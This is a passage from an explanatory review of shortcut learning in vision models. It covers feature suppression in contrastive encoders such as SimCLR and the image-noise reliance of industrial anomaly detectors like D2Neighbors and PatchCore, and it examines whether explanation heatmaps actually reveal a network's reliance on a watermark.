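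Later studies of cropping reached different conclusions. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that random crops of whole scenes often miss small objects, which weakens the representation, and proposes choosing crops around likely objects. The ultrasound study, however, found that cropping and resizing was the most useful alteration for two tasks that depend on particular objects in the image, even though one of the two crops sometimes left the object out.

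Cropping also cannot be the whole cause of the results on fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins both use it, yet Barlow Twins lost far more accuracy when people were present. Kauffmann and colleagues did not retrain either encoder with different crops to test the cause. CLIP needs a separate explanation. The researchers suggest that faces help match a picture with its caption, but they did not test this either.

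### Digits that hide objects

Experiments with artificial images test more directly whether one object can keep an encoder from learning another. Researchers call this effect feature suppression. Several features could solve the training task, but the network learns some at the expense of the others. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built images in which they could control the competing features.

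In one experiment, researchers pasted a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph, repeating it at nine fixed positions so that crops would usually keep at least one copy. They varied the number of different digit images. With only a few, many photographs share the same digit, so it hardly helps to tell them apart, whereas with many, the digit comes close to identifying the photograph. As the number rose, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A supervised network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet labels kept almost the same accuracy.

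In another experiment, closer to the case of the angler and the fish, Chen and colleagues placed two digits at random on an empty canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit always measured 20 by 20 pixels, and they enlarged the other step by step. After training an encoder on these pictures, they trained a linear classifier to recognise digits of each size, shown alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the small digit. The temperature is a setting of SimCLR's training rule, explained below.

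| Side of the large digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the large one was three times as wide, while its accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. The supervised network used the same random crops and learned both digits, so cropping suppresses the small digit only when no labels require the encoder to recognise it.

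This supports the explanation based on size, but suppression became severe only when the large digit had nine times the area of the small one. At four times the area, SimCLR still recognised the small digit 98.3% of the time. A big sturgeon takes up far more than a ninth of its holder's area, so on these figures the angler should not prevent SimCLR from recognising it. However, the thresholds for digits on an empty canvas may not apply to photographs, and changing the temperature alone shifted them considerably.

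Having several objects in a picture was not a problem in itself. When Chen and colleagues put eight digits of equal size on the canvas, SimCLR's accuracy was still about 99%.

As an extreme case, they also attached a random number to each image as extra channels beside red, green and blue. The alterations that produced the two copies did not affect these channels, so both copies carried the same number. Fewer than 15 bits of this shared information were enough to degrade SimCLR's representations of small photographs until they no longer reflected the visible picture at all. The extra channels did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input and so cannot leave the picture out.

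All of this concerns contrastive methods, and Barlow Twins is not one of them. Chen and colleagues ran a preliminary test with the random numbers on BYOL, which, like Barlow Twins, doesn't push different photographs apart, and found suppression there too. Suppression is therefore plausible in Barlow Twins, though they did not test it. They also concede that many of their images are not fully realistic.

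### Why one feature can be enough

SimCLR's training rule shows why the network has no need to learn every feature. For one copy i of a photograph, whose other copy is j, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log [ exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k) / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, k runs over all the other images in the batch, including j, and τ is the temperature. The loss is small when i resembles j much more than it resembles any other image. If the network can pick out the matching copy by the angler's jacket, learning the shape of the fins will reduce the loss very little. The lower the temperature, the more the loss depends on the images that are hardest to distinguish from i.

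In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised case with unlimited comparison images and evenly distributed, independent features. They proved the stronger result that, for any feature, an encoder that distinguishes its values and one that ignores it completely can both reach the lowest possible loss. Suppression is therefore not a sign that training stopped too early or went wrong.

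They then tested whether a lower loss goes with better representations in practice. They trained seven SimCLR encoders with different settings on photographs of objects with digits pasted on top. Encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better but the objects worse. Among 33 encoders trained on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, those with a lower loss similarly recognised colour better but shape and texture worse.

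Making the training task harder, with a low temperature or with comparison images chosen to be similar, led the encoders to learn shape and texture better but colour less well. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a further proof that an encoder minimising the loss ignores any feature shared by all the images in a comparison. This suggests comparing each angler only with other anglers, so that the presence of a person no longer helps, though the encoder might still learn to tell jackets apart instead of fish.

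These results are stronger evidence that one feature can suppress another than that an angler suppresses the fish in a photograph. A feature is useful to SimCLR only if it distinguishes one photograph from another, so the theory predicts that the encoder will learn what makes each angler different. BiLRP, however, showed that the encoder treats different anglers as similar. An encoder can do both, by marking a region as a person and also recording that person's details. But the digit experiments, unlike BiLRP, measured what a classifier could recover from the representation. By that measure, any suppression of the fish is partial, because SimCLR's classifier recovered the right fish in more than three quarters of the images with people.

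### Later explanations and remedies

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), Xue, Joshi and colleagues asked which of the many possible solutions training is likely to reach. They analysed the solution with the smallest weights in a simple linear network, because the usual training procedure tends towards simple solutions. They proved that this solution suppresses features that matter for the class when the representation has too few dimensions, or when the alterations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. The second case closely matches the cropping explanation, since crops that regularly keep part of the angler and lose part of the fish would preserve the wrong feature. The proof is for linear networks, though the researchers also report experiments with deep ones.

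Their analysis suggests using larger representations and better alterations. They also proved that adding a loss based on class labels avoids the problem in their setting, which fits the steady results of supervised networks in the digit experiments. Someone who chose a self-supervised encoder because labels were scarce may not have enough labels to add this loss.

Robinson and colleagues proposed a remedy called implicit feature modification, which needs no labels. During training, it slightly lowers the similarity between the two matching copies and raises their similarity to all other images. The features the network already uses then no longer suffice, so it has to find additional ones. This improved the recognition of colour, shape and texture together, whereas changing the temperature had only improved one at the expense of another. The gain on real photographs was small. In a version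 of MoCo, the method raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 80.4% to 81.1%.

The size of the problem also depends on the training method. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) compared SimCLR with that same version of MoCo on small photographs combined with digits. Both recognised the digits, at 99% and 98%, but SimCLR recognised the objects only 10% of the time, compared with 77% for MoCo. Since two contrastive methods can differ this much, it is less surprising that SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are less alike, gave different results on images with people. A finding about one self-supervised encoder therefore needs testing before it is applied to another.

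*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio encoders, points out that most of the proposed remedies change the training rule or the choice of comparison images but not the dataset. For the fish, an obvious alternative would be to add photographs of salmon in rivers and of people holding goldfish, so that the presence of a person would be less predictive of the class. This would help the downstream classifier directly, whatever the encoder had learned.

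Researchers still treat feature suppression as an unsolved problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address it in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*. They treat the two copies of each image as a separate class and train the encoder to make differences between images large relative to differences between copies. They trained encoders on microscope images of white blood cells and adapted them to diagnose a rare leukaemia. Their method outperformed SimCLR and the other self-supervised methods they tried, although the final test group had only 24 patients.

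Random cropping remains standard. DINOv2, a newer self-supervised encoder trained on about 142 million images, uses it as a core part of its training, according to *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025). *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) also describes random crops as key to this family of methods. The shared use of crops is a reason to repeat the fish test on DINOv2, but it isn't evidence that DINOv2 would fail, because its training rule differs from those of SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

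## Anomaly detectors: image noise on factory parts

Kauffmann and colleagues also reported a Clever Hans strategy in anomaly detectors, which factories use to find defective products. The detector they explained measures distances between the pixels of images and has no encoder. They also tested PatchCore, whose encoder learned from labelled photographs. This evidence does not concern SimCLR, Barlow Twins or CLIP, and it does not come from BiLRP.

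A factory has many images of flawless products and few of defective ones, and the next defect may not look like earlier ones. Anomaly detectors therefore usually learn from flawless images alone. They give each new image an anomaly score, which measures how much it differs from the normal training images, and the factory rejects products that score above a threshold. Most of the experiments below use MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 categories of objects and materials. Its test images have labels for the defective pixels, so researchers can compare an explanation with the defect.

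### Three detectors and a Clever Hans score

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of detector. A kernel density estimator gives an image a low anomaly score if its pixels are close to those of normal training images. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds an image, and scores it by the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Because it is trained only on normal images, it should rebuild defects badly. A deep one-class model passes an image through a neural network and scores it by how far its features are from those of normal images.

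The researchers used a form of LRP to divide each anomaly score among the pixels. They then calculated a Clever Hans score for every detector and category:

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUC in percent, the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random flawless one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect, also in percent. The table shows each detector's worst category in MVTec AD, with explanation accuracy calculated from the other two figures.

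| Detector | Category | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

In the wood example, the defects were small holes, but the stripes of the wood grain dominated the heatmap. In the bottle example, a large piece of contamination lay at the centre of the picture, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the bottle's edge.

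A detector can get a high Clever Hans score without using a Clever Hans strategy. If a heatmap evenly covers a quarter of the defect and nothing else, its cosine similarity with the whole defect is only 50%, so a perfect detector that looked only at defects could get a Clever Hans score of 50. A detector that guesses and highlights the wrong pixels could get the same score. The density estimator's third-worst category was zippers, with a score of 53.7, but its detection accuracy there was only 61.4%, so its main problem was that it mostly failed to tell good zippers from bad ones.

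Agreement with the marked defect can also be misleadingly high. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested three detectors on 120 images of small defects. In 230 of 378 alarms, the highest-scoring locations overlapped the defect. Deng then compared the same locations with defects marked in other images. For one detector and one type of camera image, the overlap rate was 68.7% with the image's own defect and 68.0% with defects from other images. The defects tended to occur in the same place, so a detector could hit them by always responding to that place. In eight of the nine combinations of detector and image type, overlap was not clearly higher with the image's own defect. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, it was 20 to 23 percentage points higher. The 2020 Clever Hans score does not correct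 for chance overlap.

The wood heatmap divides up the whole anomaly score, but detection accuracy depends only on how scores differ between defective and flawless pieces. If the grain adds about the same amount to every piece's score, it can fill most of the heatmap without affecting the ranking. Similarly, in the X-ray example with two dimensions, text that both training patients shared cancelled out of the diagnosis. An accuracy of 94.7% suggests that the defects, or something that accompanies them, still affected the scores. Retouching the holes and scoring the images again would have shown how much the holes contributed.

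### Model structure and training data

Kauffmann and colleagues concluded in 2020 that these faults come mainly from the structure of the detectors, whereas those in supervised learning come from accidental correlations in the data. They gave a separate reason for each detector's faults.

For the density estimator, the reason follows from its formula. Among images with very many pixels, the distances between different pairs become nearly equal. The score o(x) of an image x is then approximately

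o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

where x̄ is the average of the normal training images. Averaging many pieces of wood blurs away their grain, so every new piece differs from the average by roughly its whole grain pattern. More training images would not help, because they would only make the average smoother.

The autoencoder, by contrast, may rebuild a large, plain patch of contamination quite well but fail to rebuild a fine, normal pattern. The deep one-class model depends on a network that learned to ignore many kinds of variation, which may include defects.

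The argument about the density estimator is convincing, but the data still matter, since the grain has an effect only because it is present in the wood. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues also show that anomaly detectors can learn accidental correlations, just as classifiers do. They trained a detector with ImageNet photographs as the normal images and horse pictures from PASCAL VOC as the anomalies. In some pictures with the copyright tag, the detector gave its highest scores to the tag and low scores to everything else. In other pictures, it highlighted bars, grids and fences, which are common around horses.

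This detector computes a grid of values, each of which depends on a limited region of the image, and adds them up to get the anomaly score. The heatmap comes directly from this grid, so a high value over the tag is part of the score, and no separate method such as LRP has to estimate it. But the training labels marked horses as anomalous, so the task was much closer to supervised classification than to factory inspection. The heatmaps also don't show whether the detector would still recognise these horses without the tag, because Liznerski and colleagues did not erase it. Bertoldo and Decencière (2022) repeated the experiment in a reproducibility report, *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, and got similar heatmaps, but they note that the experiment has no quantitative measure.

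To remedy structural faults, Kauffmann and colleagues put the scores of their three detectors on a common scale and averaged them. The combined detector had a lower average Clever Hans score than the deep one-class model, but also a lower detection accuracy. They ranked it first when they considered both measures. They also expected it to handle new data better, but did not test this under changed conditions.

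### How D2Neighbors measures distance

The 2024 study by Kauffmann and colleagues included such a test. Its figures below come from the August 2024 preprint. The researchers built a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which is closely related to the density estimator of 2020. It compares a new image x with each of N normal training images u_j, pixel by pixel:

o(x) = −(1/γ) · log [ (1/N) · Σ_j exp(−γ · ‖x − u_j‖²) ]

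Here ‖x − u_j‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The formula is a soft minimum, so the closest training images count most. With γ = 1 and squared distances of 2, 10 and 10, the score is about 3.1, while the ordinary average is 7.3. The researchers chose γ so that roughly a quarter of the training images had a real influence on the score.

To explain a score, they first divided it among the training images, with the largest shares going to the closest ones. They then split each squared distance by pixel and by frequency. Low frequencies are patterns that change slowly across an image, such as shading, and high frequencies change from one pixel to the next, as grain and noise do. Any difference image Δ = x − u_j can be written as a sum of such patterns v_k, and its squared length is

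‖Δ‖² = Σ_k Σ_i Σ_i' Δ_i · Δ_i' · v_k,i · v_k,i'

where k runs over the frequency patterns, and i and i' both run over the pixels. Every term belongs to one frequency and two pixels. The terms pair pixels of the same difference image, whereas BiLRP pairs regions of two pictures. Adding up over i' leaves one score for each pixel and frequency.

In a two-pixel example, the new image differs from a training image by 3 at the first pixel and 1 at the second, so the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. There are only two patterns, a smooth one in which both pixels have the same value and an alternating one in which they have opposite values.

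| | Smooth pattern | Alternating pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pixel** | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| **Second pixel** | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 8 | 2 | 10 |

An ordinary heatmap would show the row totals. In the column totals, 8 points come from low frequency and 2 from high frequency. The split does not change the detector's score.

### High frequencies in five categories

Kauffmann and colleagues explained D2Neighbors only where it seemed to work well. They kept bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, where its F1 score was about 0.9 or more, and dropped the other ten categories.

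On these five, most of the anomaly score came from pixels with the defect. A smaller but noticeable part came from the background. Splitting the score by frequency showed that the background part came mainly from high frequencies, while the defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the detector responded to the border of the bottle, the printing on the capsule, specks on the pill, the stripes of the wood and single bristles of the toothbrush. The researchers averaged the frequency results over all defective test images, not just a few chosen pictures. They showed no such average for flawless images, so we can't tell whether the noise helped to separate good products from bad or added a similar amount to both.

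The F1 score is also a weak sign that the detector worked. It combines missed defects and false alarms:

F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + false alarms + missed)

Most MVTec test images show defects. The standard test set has 109 defective capsules and 23 flawless ones, so a program that rejected every capsule would have an F1 of 0.90. On pills, with 141 defective and 26 flawless, it would have an F1 of 0.92. D2Neighbors scored about the same, with 0.91 on capsules and 0.92 on pills. In the 2020 study, the density estimator had a detection accuracy of 56.2% on capsules, little better than guessing. When such a detector correctly rejects an image, the result may come more from a low threshold than from any strategy, sound or unsound.

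### A change of resizing method

To test whether the high frequencies mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues changed the method for shrinking the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide has about 21 original pixels for each pixel of the small version. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps only one of them, so the small image is as grainy as the single pixels it is made from. The new method used antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels into a smoother image that looks slightly better to a person.

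The researchers trained each detector on images from the old method and tested it on images from both. They repeated the experiment with a blur filter in front of each detector in both training and testing. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five categories.

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
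| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 version | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 version | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The standard version of D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its score fell most for wood, from 0.93 to 0.67, and hardly changed for pills. This agrees with the explanations, since grain covers the whole surface of the wood.

The ℓ1 and ℓ4 versions replace the squared differences with absolute differences or fourth powers, which changes how much faint but widespread differences count. Suppose noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each and a defect changes 10 pixels by 1 each. The defect contributes 10 in all three versions. The noise contributes 100 in the ℓ1 version, 10 in the standard version and 0.1 in the ℓ4 version. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore expected the ℓ1 version to depend most on noise, and on average it lost the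 most.

The ℓ1 version's large average loss comes mostly from capsules, where its score fell from 0.91 to 0.45, and from wood. On bottles and toothbrushes, the ℓ4 version lost the most of the three, although the preprint describes it as generally the most resilient in all categories. The exponent evidently matters for capsules, which lie on a rough surface that produces noise all over the picture, but it doesn't explain the losses in every category.

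### Would a new threshold be enough?

Less noise can cause missed defects in a simple way. Suppose a piece of wood with a hole gets 9 points from the hole and 4 from noise. Its score is 13, and with a threshold of 11 the factory rejects it. If the new resizing method removes the noise, the score drops to 9 and the piece passes inspection, although the hole is still there. (In D2Neighbors the noise would shrink rather than disappear, because the stored training images keep theirs.)

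Resizing also removes noise from flawless pieces. If their scores fall from between 5 and 7 to between 1 and 3, the piece with the hole still has the highest score. The factory can then lower the threshold from 11 to 7 and make the same decisions as before. But if resizing had also smoothed the hole so that it contributed only 2 points, the piece would score lower than some flawless ones, and no threshold could separate them.

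The preprint does not report which of these happened. It gives F1 scores and missed defects, which both depend on the threshold, but no measure of ranking such as the AUC, and it does not describe how the researchers set the threshold. They write that antialiasing reduces the anomaly scores of every image, which suggests a shift that a lower threshold could correct. BIFOLD similarly says that less noise makes a detector treat every item as normal.

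A threshold low enough to reject every product would give an average F1 of about 0.88 in these five categories. All four detectors scored below 0.88 after the change, so the researchers cannot have chosen new thresholds to maximize F1, and at least part of the loss comes from the threshold. This doesn't show that a useful threshold existed, because a factory gains nothing from rejecting everything. Reporting the AUC before and after the change would have shown how much worse the detectors became at ranking defective products above good ones.

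Setting a threshold is also difficult. Deng used 150 flawless images to set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%. One detector built on DINOv2 had an AUC of 0.974, but at its threshold it caught only 70.7% of small defects on average. That share ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% across three random divisions of the data, while the AUC barely changed. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence would require at least 299 flawless images, and the guarantee would lapse when the imaging conditions changed. A factory that updates its image software may not know that it has to set the threshold again even if the detector ranks products as well as before.

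### What the blur repair shows

The blur restored every detector's F1 score to at least its original value, or within a point of it, and the detectors did about as well or better on the old images. They therefore did not need the high frequencies for their original accuracy. Similarly, the CLIP repair removed the response to the logo without lowering accuracy on ordinary trucks.

However, the blur makes the two kinds of images nearly alike before they reach the detector, so almost any detector should produce similar scores for both. A stricter comparison would have trained the detectors on antialiased images without blur. If they had then done just as well, the problem would have been the mismatch between training and test images, not a preference for noise itself.

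The researchers also chose the repair knowing which change the test would simulate. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), citing RobustAD, a benchmark of real changes in imaging conditions, warns that training with the same disturbances used in a test can leak information about the test into training, and that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. Blurring would not correct for a new lamp or a tilted camera, and it could hide fine defects such as hairline cracks.

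### PatchCore and the bent bristles

PatchCore is a more capable detector than D2Neighbors and works on features instead of pixels. A pretrained network, WideResNet-50, turns each patch k of an image into a list of numbers φ_k(x). PatchCore keeps a memory bank of such lists from normal images and computes

o(x) = max_k min_j ‖φ_k(x) − u_j‖

where u_j is now an entry in the memory bank. Each patch gets its distance to the closest normal patch, and the patch with the largest distance sets the score for the whole image. In *Exploring the Importance of Pretrained Feature Extractors*, Heckler (2023) notes that such detectors most often use networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and illustrates how PatchCore's results depend on the choice of network.

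After the change in resizing, PatchCore's average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85. About three quarters of this loss came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. The average over the other four categories fell from 0.93 to 0.91. The toothbrush test set has 42 images, 30 of them defective, so the main evidence against PatchCore comes from few images.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested PatchCore but apparently did not explain its predictions, since all the heatmaps and frequency results they present for anomaly detection are for D2Neighbors. For the toothbrushes, they suggest that antialiasing may weaken some defects, such as very thin bent bristles, until PatchCore's network can no longer detect them. If so, the high frequencies contained the defect itself, and relying on them was not a Clever Hans strategy.

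The blur results make this explanation doubtful. Blurring should make thin bristles even fainter, yet when blur was applied, PatchCore's F1 on toothbrushes was 1.00 on the old images and 0.98 on the new ones. The network could evidently still detect the defects when the images in the memory bank were equally smooth. A mismatch between sharp training images and smooth test images fits both results better, though nobody has tested this directly.

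### Changed lighting and newer encoders

Researchers knew before 2024 that irrelevant variation can mislead anomaly detectors. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues warned that noise can dominate distances and mask anomalies, and that new lighting or cameras can change what normal images look like. More recent tests measure how much such variation reduces detection performance, and many report the AUC, which the resizing test does not.

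*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) applied noise, blur, colour changes and perspective shifts to factory images. PatchCore's AUC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another detector's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Changes in image quality can therefore harm the ranking itself. The test combined several disturbances, so it does not show the effect of noise or blur alone. On AeBAD, a benchmark with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle, PatchCore lost only 1.6 points, but it started much lower, at 71.9%.

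Detectors that use features from CLIP or self-supervised encoders still have the problem. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with different encoders on MVTec AD 2, which includes lighting absent from training, and on AeBAD-S, a version of AeBAD. It also tested a correction that uses eight flawless images from the new conditions. The correction finds the directions in which the features of these eight images differ and removes those directions from the features of all images. This assumes that flawless products differ mainly in irrelevant ways. The figures are AUCs in percent.

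| Detector and encoder | VisA (no deliberate change) | MVTec AD 2 | MVTec AD 2, corrected | AeBAD-S | AeBAD-S, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, WideResNet-50 | 94.3 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| AnomalyDINO, small DINOv2 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| SubspaceAD, large DINOv2 | 98.1 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 73.6 | 88.1 |
| WinCLIP, CLIP | 75.4 | 62.9 | 79.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 |

The gap between VisA and the other two benchmarks is larger than the effect of changed conditions alone, because the products and defects also differ. The gains from the correction are better evidence of that effect. On MVTec AD 2, all four detectors improved by at least 10 points without a change of encoder, so their features already contained useful information that irrelevant variation had obscured. On AeBAD-S, only the detector with the large DINOv2 encoder improved much.

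A comparison within one benchmark suggests that lighting has a smaller effect. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) sorted another detector's results on MVTec AD 2 by lighting condition, using the same products each time. Under one changed condition, the AUC was 5.1 points lower than under regular lighting for one version of the detector and 1.7 points lower for another. Each comparison had only 4 to 12 flawless images per category, so the exact figures are uncertain. Changed lighting may harm outlining the defect more than flagging the image. On a measure of outlining, the second version lost 9.3 points, and *SuperAD* (2025) cites a drop of 51.1% for a detector called MSFlow under mixed lighting. The industrial track of a 2026 competition, described in *SuperADD* (2026), uses this benchmark to test robustness to lighting.

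The clearest answer to the question about thresholds comes from Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*. They distinguish two ways a detector can fail when conditions change. The features may have lost the information that separates defects from normal products, or the features may be fine while the stored normal images are out of date. To tell these apart, they kept each encoder fixed, added 16 flawless images from the new conditions to the stored ones, and measured

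recovered fraction = (AUC after update − AUC before update) / (AUC in old conditions − AUC before update)

For example, if a detector fell from 95% to 55% and the update brought it back to 93%, it would have regained 38 of the 40 points it lost, a recovered fraction of 0.95. They applied this to simple nearest-neighbour detectors on RobustAD, in every changed condition where a detector had lost at least 5 points.

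| Encoder | Average AUC lost (points) | Median recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.9 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2 | 39.8 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | 45.2 | 0.99 |
| WideResNet-50 | 41.2 | 0.93 |

The researchers also gave the detectors 16 extra images from the old conditions when measuring the original AUC, so the recovery isn't simply due to having more images.

A new threshold could not have repaired these losses, because the AUC depends only on how the detector ranks images, and that ranking had become worse. This can happen in a detector like PatchCore, which scores an image by the largest distance between any of its patches and the closest match in memory. If new lighting moves an ordinary patch to a distance of 12, a defect at a distance of 9 no longer affects the score. Once memory includes a few normal images under the new lighting, the ordinary patch has a close match, and the defect determines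 the score again.

The CLIP-based detectors lost the most and recovered almost completely, so their encoder still represented the defects under the new conditions. The comparison between encoders is approximate because each average covers the conditions in which that detector had failed. RobustAD also varies how a camera records an object rather than how software shrinks the image. Rebuilding D2Neighbors and PatchCore with a few antialiased normal images would show whether the resizing losses have the same cause.

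## A controlled watermark experiment: does highlighting show reliance?

In most of the cases so far, the researchers start from a heatmap or BiLRP drawing that marks something irrelevant in a picture, and conclude that the network relies on it. *Feature salience* (Clark and colleagues, February 2026; code shared under the name braindatalab) tested this inference. They trained some classifiers that depended on a watermark and others that did not, then compared the heatmaps and found that the watermark stood out in all of them.

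### Cats, dogs and a pale logo

The researchers took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats carried it, so it didn't help. The clean version had no watermarks. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with lettering at the top of the picture, covering 12% of the pixels. The researchers trained small networks with three convolutional layers on each version.

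The confounded model relied on the mark, but only partly. Its AUC was 0.92 on test images where the mark followed the same pattern as in training. It was 0.79 on images where cats and dogs carried the mark equally often, which is still far better than guessing.

Clark and colleagues then put the watermark on every test image and drew heatmaps with five methods, two of them variants of LRP. For each heatmap they calculated

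relative importance = (average score of a watermark pixel) / (average score of any pixel)

and ignored plus and minus signs. The value was around 2 when the mark was present and around 1 for the same area when it was absent. This held for the confounded model, the balanced model and the clean model, which had never seen a watermark. Placing the mark at random positions gave similar results.

The table shows the percentage of variation in relative importance (R²) that each factor explains. The last two rows, a simple edge filter and raw pixel brightness, are baselines that use no classifier.

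| Method | Mark present or absent in the test image | Confounded or balanced training | Confounded or clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 10 |
| Edge filter | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw pixels | 51 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the watermark had been a useful hint in training explained at most 3% of the variation. All five methods gave it slightly more importance in the confounded model than in the balanced one. The difference was statistically reliable but too small to help someone looking at a single heatmap. In the last column, the clean model's heatmaps gave the watermark more importance than the confounded model's did, which is the opposite of what the usual reading of heatmaps would predict.

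### Why a bright mark stands out

In LRP, a pixel's contribution to the next layer is its value multiplied by a weight. If two pixels have the same weight of 0.1, a pixel in a white letter with the value 0.9 contributes 0.09, and a pixel in dark fur with the value 0.3 contributes 0.03. The letter pixel therefore gets three times as much relevance as the fur pixel, even though their weights are equal.

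To see whether brightness mattered in this way, Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel values, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The pictures stayed the same, and newly trained classifiers did just as well. LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without a watermark. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, another variant of LRP, still assigned it more, which fits a sensitivity to sharp edges.

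A further experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. The researchers trained classifiers to tell animals from vehicles, using 30,000 photographs. For the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the class. With four of the five explanation methods, the importance given to lightness depended mostly on how bright the test image was, whichever model was being explained. Only deconvolution behaved as a good indicator of reliance should, giving lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the confounded model.

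### The argument from salience

These results support an objection to every finding that rests on highlighting alone. When people infer from a heatmap that a network uses a mark, they assume the heatmap would look different if the network ignored the mark. If a conspicuous mark is highlighted in both cases, the heatmap is not evidence of whether the network uses it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If one network in ten relies on a mark, and heatmaps highlight the mark in 95% of the networks that rely on it and 5% of those that don't, seeing it highlighted raises the probability of reliance from 10% to 68%. If heatmaps instead also highlight the mark in 90% of the networks that don't rely on it, the probability rises only to 10.5%.

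The heatmaps can still be correct for individual images even if the objection holds. LRP divides up one output, and a watermark pasted over fur changes the values used to compute that output, even in a network that was never trained on watermarked images. But a Clever Hans strategy is a learned behavior across many images, so dividing up one output may not reveal it.

A network can also use a watermark without using it as a clue to the class. Suppose pixel A contains a dog signal plus the watermark's brightness, and pixel B contains only the watermark's brightness. A network that computes A − B recovers the dog signal. It needs B, so a heatmap should highlight B, even though B has no connection with dogs. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark and colleagues point out that a balanced model may use its watermarks this way, in which case "correcting" it would only make it worse.

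The researchers' measure of importance also ignores signs, so a mark with scores of +5 and −5 counts as much as a mark with two scores of +5, although the first pair cancels and the second pushes the output towards "dog". A person looking at a red and blue heatmap might see that difference. The researchers also didn't measure the importance of the animals. A mark that covers 12% of the pixels at twice the average importance receives about 24% of the total, so most of the importance lay elsewhere. They tested only one network design, with the default settings of each method. The results are enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who infers reliance from a heatmap, but they don't establish that every method fails on every network.

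### Tags on hand X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, each added artificially. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

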